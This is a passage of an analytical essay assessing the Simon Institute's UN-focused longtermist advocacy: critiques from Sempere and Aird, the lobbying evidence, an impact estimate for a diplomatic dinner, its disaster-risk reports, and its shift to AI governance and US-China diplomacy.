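He also argued that SI dealt mostly with international civil servants, who have no voters to mobilise. Aird answered that members of the European Parliament do have voters, and that UN delegates represent governments that have them too. The exchange ended there, but the workshop slides partly support Aird. Stauffer and colleagues describe international policymaking as a two-level game, in which diplomats bargain with each other abroad while their governments bargain at home, and a move in one negotiation can make a coalition possible in the other. If so, a campaign in one country can change what its delegate in Geneva can agree to. They also think international organisations are less exposed to public pressure than national governments,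 so the effect is probably weaker than in domestic politics.

### What the lobbying research supports

Aird asked whether anyone had compared historical cases of groups that began with public campaigns, with private advocacy or by building up an organisation. Seifert said that two forthcoming working papers covered the evidence, and that insider strategies seemed more promising. He reported, mainly from research in the United States, that advocates' performance correlates with their number of network connections and their knowledge of institutions, but that a campaign's budget does not correlate with its success. He added that a systematic review of advice to academics on engaging with policy was consistent with this. He linked to the studies without naming them and said that the conclusion could deserve more scrutiny.

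The finding about budgets is encouraging for an organisation with two founders and hardly any money. But it comes from comparing expensive campaigns with cheap ones, not campaigns with insider work. Suppose two rich lobbies spend the same amount on opposite sides of a bill. One wins and the other loses, so spending doesn't predict the result, even though neither could have won without campaigning.

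The finding about connections is closer to the evidence Seifert needs, but the cause could run the other way, since officials are more likely to talk to people who have won before. Money may also buy connections. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the AI industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, and those meetings are insider work by people who were paid to attend. Geneva also differs from Washington, where lobbyists work on legislators who can pass a law by majority vote. A diplomat in Geneva often needs nearly everyone in the room to agree.

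The research therefore gives some reason to think that contacts and knowledge of institutions help. It doesn't show that insiders do better than outsiders, and it doesn't compare starting points, as Aird had asked. Aird, who hadn't read the studies, called it a small update in favour of insider strategies, which seems about right. He also suggested an easier way to defend SI. Since nobody knows when the important windows will open, longtermists should have a portfolio, with some groups working on the near ones and others, like SI, on those further away. Seifert agreed. On this view, SI only has to show that too few people are doing patient insider work, not that such work is best.

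### Whether the UN is worth the effort

Even a trusted insider achieves little in an institution that has little influence. Stauffer and Seifert chose multilateral work, which brings many states together, for several reasons. Reducing catastrophic risk, for example by detecting outbreaks, is a global public good, which each country tends to leave to the others. International bodies give states a neutral place to exchange information, and the norms and standards these bodies set affect national policy. Security concerns seemed to heavily constrain national efforts. Finally, the other longtermist policy organisations worked mostly on the United States and Britain, which left the UN neglected.

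The forecaster Nuño Sempere was not persuaded by the year-one review. He wrote that he had started with a fairly strong expectation that the UN was mediocre and not that relevant. He noted that the United States and Russia had agreed New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, outside the UN, and said the Biological Weapons Convention's budget was so low that he thought worse of the UN's competence. The Simon Institute (SI) had claimed that no single country could deal with any of the key risks. He replied that avoiding an AI arms race between the United States, China and perhaps Britain might be enough to leave the world in a decent position. He still thought a grant to SI made sense as a gamble with a large possible benefit. He later added that he didn't think he had been exactly wrong, but that he had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation and would now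 give such feedback in private.

His two examples are weaker than they look. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) reports that New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. This ended nearly half a century of such treaties between the two countries. A deal between two powers can achieve what the UN can't, but it lasts only as long as both want it. The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention chose to give it a small budget, so the budget is little evidence of how competent UN staff are. It suggests that those states don't want a strong convention, and better advice in Geneva may not change that.

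SI promised, in a footnote to the same review, a separate post on the value of working with the UN. By July 2025 no such post had appeared on Seifert's Forum profile (konrad), where the review was still his latest post. He told Sempere that he had meant to reply in depth but that it was never the best use of his time. The workshop slides contain the nearest thing to a defence, but they are undated and unfinished, and several are still marked for revision.

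Stauffer and colleagues answer three objections there. The first is that the UN is weak. They reply that nothing else can replace it, because it offers instruments such as treaties, and that its weakness leaves room for improvement. But an institution can be irreplaceable and still impossible to improve. The second objection is that engaging with the UN is too difficult. They reply that a lack of evidence is no reason not to engage, but the same could be said of almost anything. Their reply to the third objection, that national policy matters more, is stronger. They say national policy is necessary but probably not sufficient, because an event in a small country can grow into a global catastrophe.

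Others in effective altruism had the same argument that year in the comments on *EA and the United Nations*, a Forum post that urged the movement to take the UN more seriously. One commenter put the UN's 2020 spending at about $63 billion, doubted that it did 40 times as much good as effective altruism, and thought that nobody could steer an organisation that large. Another replied that the UN matters as a place where states set policy, and that people can work on any of its hundreds of parts without trying to fix the whole. SI's work fits that reply, since SI never proposed reforming the UN's bureaucracy.

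How much the UN matters probably depends on the risk. A new pathogen could escape from a laboratory in almost any country, so the least careful state can endanger all the others, and a forum that includes everyone is valuable. For now, advanced AI is different because the chips, computing infrastructure and capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). If those two agreed on limits, the other 191 members would add fairly little in the short run, and if they didn't, the others could hardly make them. SI's best argument for the UN is therefore weakest for AI, the problem it has turned to. However, SI no longer works only through UN meetings. The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, a notice for an event in Washington, describes SI as supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI and facilitating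 direct discussions with China. The UN also has less money because major contributors are cutting their payments, according to *In Defense of Multilateralism* (Barrett, Guéhenno and colleagues, 2026).

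## What the Simon Institute's first year showed and how its strategy changed

When Stauffer and Seifert launched SI, they gave themselves two years, until mid-March 2023, to show the first signs of impact. They named five signs they expected to see within 18 months, which they would measure with surveys and case studies. Their board would then judge whether they had succeeded. One reader, Aaron Gertler, admired the commitment but found some of the measures a bit fuzzy. Seifert agreed and explained that SI had no baselines yet, but would establish them through its first pilots by the end of September 2021 and then have a year to collect data.

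SI published an account of its first year in April 2022. It had received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000), held 18 events with 504 attendees, published 14 texts, and built a database of 270 key contacts. That is a lot for an organisation with one full-time employee, but these figures only measure activity, and many of the 504 attendees were not policymakers. At least five of the ten talks SI listed were for effective altruism groups or centres that study existential risk and related questions.

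The five signs are a better test:

| Expected sign | Evidence after one year |
|---|---|
| Policymakers use insights and tools from SI's training | Good ratings for an event with 80 attendees, but no example of anyone using a tool |
| Policymakers better understand catastrophic risks and longtermism | Two international organisations said they wanted to understand these risks better |
| Longtermists better understand international policymaking | A Cambridge researcher called SI's help instrumental, and an Oxford philosopher planned to clarify concepts for use in policy |
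| Individuals improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls and three examples of people who made a decision |
| SI's research can pass peer review | One paper accepted, two rejected |

SI had met the fifth sign as worded, and the third and fourth had some support, mostly from what people told SI. The evidence was weakest for the first two, the only ones about policymakers. SI was only halfway to its deadline, and COVID-19 had pushed most of its UN events online. It promised a more systematic assessment for the third quarter of 2022. Still, the review contained no comparison with the baselines Seifert had promised, so readers could not tell whether any official understood more than before.

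### What the diplomatic dinner was worth

SI's most precise claim was about the value of a dinner. In November 2021, biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came to Geneva for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states. SI arranged lunches and dinners for them, including one dinner with senior people from national delegations and international organisations. A grantmaker in longtermist biosecurity said they would have paid about $50,000 for that dinner. It cost SI $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, so it was apparently worth seven or eight times what SI spent.

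The Simon Institute presented this as an estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. But the $50,000 is what one person thought the dinner was worth, and the researchers were coming to Geneva anyway. If they had a 40% chance of arranging an equally good dinner without SI, then SI added 60% of the value, or $30,000, and the ratio falls to between four and five. SI wrote that the researchers would have been "unlikely" to meet these people in such a setting without its help, but gave no probability.

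Sharing the credit lowers the ratio again. A dinner to introduce researchers to diplomats needs researchers, so if SI claims the full $30,000, the researchers can make a similar claim, and the two claims together exceed the value of the dinner. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. SI adds $30,000 if it joins after the researchers and nothing if it joins first, so its average is $15,000, a little over twice the cost.

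These probabilities are invented, and the real ratio could be higher or lower. The grantmaker was also guessing what the new contacts would lead to. The dinner did nothing for the long-term future if nobody there ever acts differently because of it, but $50,000 is far too little if one delegate later helps strengthen the convention. SI chose the dinner as a highlight, so the ratio is weak evidence about its other events. SI called its impact estimates educated guesses at best.

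Nuño Sempere, who also doubted that the UN mattered much, questioned several of SI's impact claims in the comments. He first offered to write an "overly negative and perhaps inaccurate comment", and Seifert welcomed it. Sempere then wrote that the opening sections had struck him as "fake-ish". He asked whether SI's workshop series with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would have happened without SI, how much of the series' value was due to SI, and what the "mandates" from UN institutions involved. Because SI had mostly worked with partners, he was very unsure of both its Shapley value and its counterfactual value. He also thought that such a young organisation should have presented its work more as a series of experiments.

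Sempere sketched a model in which SI influences a UN agenda, which influences the UN's development goals, which in turn influence foreign aid. He guessed that the model was wrong and asked SI for a better one. Seifert replied briefly that the critiques were very reasonable and that SI was using them in its communication with effective altruists. He added that SI now had about two years of funding, and that Sempere might understandably remain undecided.

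Sempere later softened his criticism and called the standard he had set "in some sense inhuman". That is fair, since two people with little money can't run a controlled trial on diplomats. But they could have sent their partners one email asking how likely the workshop would have been to happen without them.

### Lessons about funders and diplomats

Raising money was harder than the founders had expected. SI sent six proposals, for a total of about $600,000, to EA Funds, which makes grants from donations within effective altruism. It received $46,000. According to SI, funders worried mainly that it had ambitious, public plans but little record of working with policymakers in a way that limited the risk of harm. They also thought that an organisation would be harder to evaluate and shut down than two individuals. But the founders believed that they needed an institution to be credible in Geneva.

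One fund agreed to pay for a minimal version of SI, provided that SI did not seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. When the review appeared, Seifert's salary was secure only until June. Stauffer spent at most 60% of his time on SI because he depended on a salary from the University of Geneva.

Their quiet way of working made this worse. SI had not posted on the Forum since its launch, and effective altruists could see almost nothing of what it had done. Any organisation that works mainly through private contacts has this problem, since delegates rarely want a grant report to say that a private conversation changed their minds.

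SI's pandemic exercise was a three-hour simulation of an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. Serious games like this one had scored well in Stauffer and Seifert's comparison of methods, which took account of time pressure in politics. But many diplomats couldn't take three hours out of their day, and many would also have needed security clearance. SI concluded that it had to bring the exercise to places where diplomats already worked and trained, such as their countries' missions in Geneva.

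SI also found that it couldn't talk about existential risk the same way everywhere. Different UN bodies work in terms of security, development, sustainability or human rights. Some officials wanted to hear about progress and found talk of extinction off-putting. Others thought the proposed solutions relied on a techno-utopian worldview, which didn't fit their idea of a sustainable life within the planet's limits. SI decided to adapt its message to each audience, but warned that this could cause confusion.

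The most important lesson was that many officials understood risk distributions (the range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is) even less well than SI had expected. They asked why they should focus on unlikely things when nearly everything already happening seemed dangerous too.

An official has to decide how to divide a budget between two hypothetical hazards. One kills 10,000 people every year. The other has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100 million, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If she looks only at what will probably happen, she will spend everything on the first hazard, and in 999 years out of 1,000 she will seem to have been right.

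This is the best support in the review for SI's focus on how officials process information. But it rests on SI's impressions, and the officials' question isn't always a mistake. An official may understand the arithmetic and have other reasons for asking, which a course in risk distributions wouldn't address. She may doubt the one-in-a-thousand figure, for which there is much less evidence than for the 10,000 deaths, or she may think that her first duty is to people who are dying now.

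### Our Common Agenda

The Simon Institute (SI) hoped that a shared political text would work better than repeated explanation. In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. He wrote that some risks were now existential and called for an effort to define and identify them better. SI judged 17 of the report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. UN officials with no interest in longtermism now had a reason to discuss existential risks, because the head of their own organisation had raised them.

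According to SI, the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two research organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, helped introduce those ideas into the report through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. SI did not introduce the ideas itself, but the episode is a good example of insider influence and better evidence for it than anything SI had done. It also shows that people can have this influence without living in Geneva, since Ord was at Oxford and the centre is in Cambridge.

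SI became involved afterwards. It had planned to approach the organisations involved in carrying out the agenda, but they approached SI first because of its workshops and publications. SI planned to write a briefing on existential risk for a high-level UN advisory board, help with a first UN report on global risks, and build an alliance of supportive states before the UN's Summit of the Future, then due in September 2023. A year earlier, Seifert had expected most of SI's impact to come 5 to 20 years after its launch, but SI now described a rare window of opportunity and asked for about $4 million to use it.

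It got part of that quickly. By July 2022 SI had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. Together, the grants were nearly eight times its first-year income and well above the $650,000 it needed to employ both founders for two years. They show that some funders had become more confident in SI, but its evidence about policymakers was no stronger than in April.

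### Two reports on extreme risks

SI said that after the workshop with the Cambridge centre, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council had "stated an interest in developing a better understanding" of global catastrophic risks. Sempere called this extremely non-committal and asked what it would lead to. It led to more than he had expected when, in 2023, Stauffer and Seifert wrote a report with staff from both organisations and researchers from two British universities. SI paid for the literature review and the survey behind the report, which kept the UN's costs low.

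Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues asked specialists which of the 302 hazards on the two organisations' existing list could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and how, and used 254 of the responses in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023). The paper identifies ten such hazards, including volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear agents and international armed conflict. It treats climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create other hazards or make them worse. AI did not seem to be on the original list, and the paper suggests that its findings could inform an update.

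Their main advice was that governments should stop planning mostly for the most likely events and prioritize the hazards that could escalate furthest. They also wanted research into "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop a growing disaster. This advice is useful for a disaster agency, but a minister can't tell from a list of hazards that could escalate how likely each one is. Such a list can include both algal blooms and nuclear war, though they are far from equally dangerous.

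SI also delivered UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), according to Digital Watch's profile of SI. The 61-page study covers biotechnology and AI. UNDRR argued that the risks from new technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past but no longer are, and that existential risk falls within the scope of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk for 2015 to 2030. SI's lesson about framing seems to have helped here, because disaster officials could treat human extinction as a disaster risk without becoming longtermists.

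Both reports still added to the reading that SI had set out to help officials with. The best defence of them is that cutting 302 hazards down to ten is a way of selecting information, and perhaps the most useful way for someone with no time.

### The move to AI

In April 2022 SI still preferred to work on risk in general, because it thought this suited international discussions better and stopped people from seeing SI as partisan. The following year it narrowed its work to AI. According to the EA Forum, SI made the change because it recognized AI as one of the most consequential technologies of our time. That is a good reason to work on AI, but it was nearly as good in 2022, so it doesn't fully explain why SI changed its focus when it did.

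The Simon Institute's 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, suggests a more practical route. SI had held three workshops on preparing the UN for the future, in support of *Our Common Agenda*, where AI governance emerged as an important subject for the Compact. SI then read what other organisations had submitted by the end of January 2023, looked for something to add, and chose foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It explained that developers make these models more capable by adding computing power but can't predict which capabilities will appear.

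Money may have played a part too, since SI's early money troubles gave it reason to notice what funders would support. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a recommended grant of $1,461,194 over two years. The foundation described SI as working on global catastrophic risks, but made the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. This doesn't show that SI changed course to please a funder, because the foundation may have liked the direction SI was already taking.

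SI followed the negotiations on the Compact through 2024 and commented on several drafts. According to Schmidt's summary of its response to the first draft, SI asked states to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI and to agree on red lines, thresholds beyond which the risks would be unacceptable. It also pointed out that the draft did not settle where and how countries would make decisions about AI. World leaders adopted the Compact in New York that September, according to *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024). They did so at the Summit of the Future, which took place a year later than SI had planned for.

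The Compact committed states to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the United Nations (2026) noted before the first meeting. According to Digital Watch, in 2025 SI recommended how to design the Dialogue and a new UN scientific panel on AI, and held workshops to support the negotiations. SI also trained diplomats in New York, in English and French, and briefed missions in Geneva. This work is much closer to what Stauffer and Seifert had planned in 2021 than the online sessions of their first year were.

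About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries came to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a notice from the German political foundation FES. Brookings concluded that the UN's forum was advancing, but that China wanted to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

SI's share of the credit for all this is even harder to work out than its share of the credit for a dinner. Hundreds of contributors, including China and Microsoft, sent in views on the Compact, and states might well have created a similar forum without SI. Attendance doesn't show SI's influence, because governments come when the UN invites them. It would be more useful to ask negotiators which words they changed after an SI briefing, and what they would have written otherwise.

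More recently SI has turned to diplomacy between the United States and China. In a notice for a San Francisco event, it argued that export controls help to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check", but that the West also needs more diplomacy. It said that a shortage of diplomats, especially American ones, leaves rivals and allies guessing about what the United States wants. SI offered to help fill this gap by drawing on its independence and its relationships with governments around the world.

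This comes close to Sempere's suggestion in 2022 that restraint by a few powers might matter more for AI than the UN. It also makes framing harder for SI. An American audience may like to hear about keeping authoritarian capabilities in check, but a Chinese official reading the same notice could reasonably wonder how independent SI is. In 2022 SI worried that different messages for different audiences would cause confusion. If those audiences are rival powers, SI could also lose the trust its work depends on.

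Seifert has said little in his own name about AI, but two of his Forum comments fit this turn to diplomacy. He wrote the first between the April 2022 review and his reply to Sempere, and in it he complained that too many effective altruists get stuck on big theoretical questions. He thought most problems other than the safety of artificial general intelligence did not need new intellectual insights, and he suspected that even that one might be mainly about leadership and governance. This seems at odds with SI's view that robust policy ideas were lacking. He may have meant that the missing work was practical, such as turning a known principle into a text that states could sign.

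He wrote the second comment later, in a discussion of poverty, and said he had not thought about it enough. He asked whether others agreed that it was not obvious AI could remove the causes of failed coordination at higher levels of governance, since these were questions of trust between people. He is probably right about the present, but AI might change how much trust an agreement requires. If the United States and China had a system that could reliably detect cheating, each could rely less on the other's word. They would still have to agree on who builds the system and who gets to inspect it.
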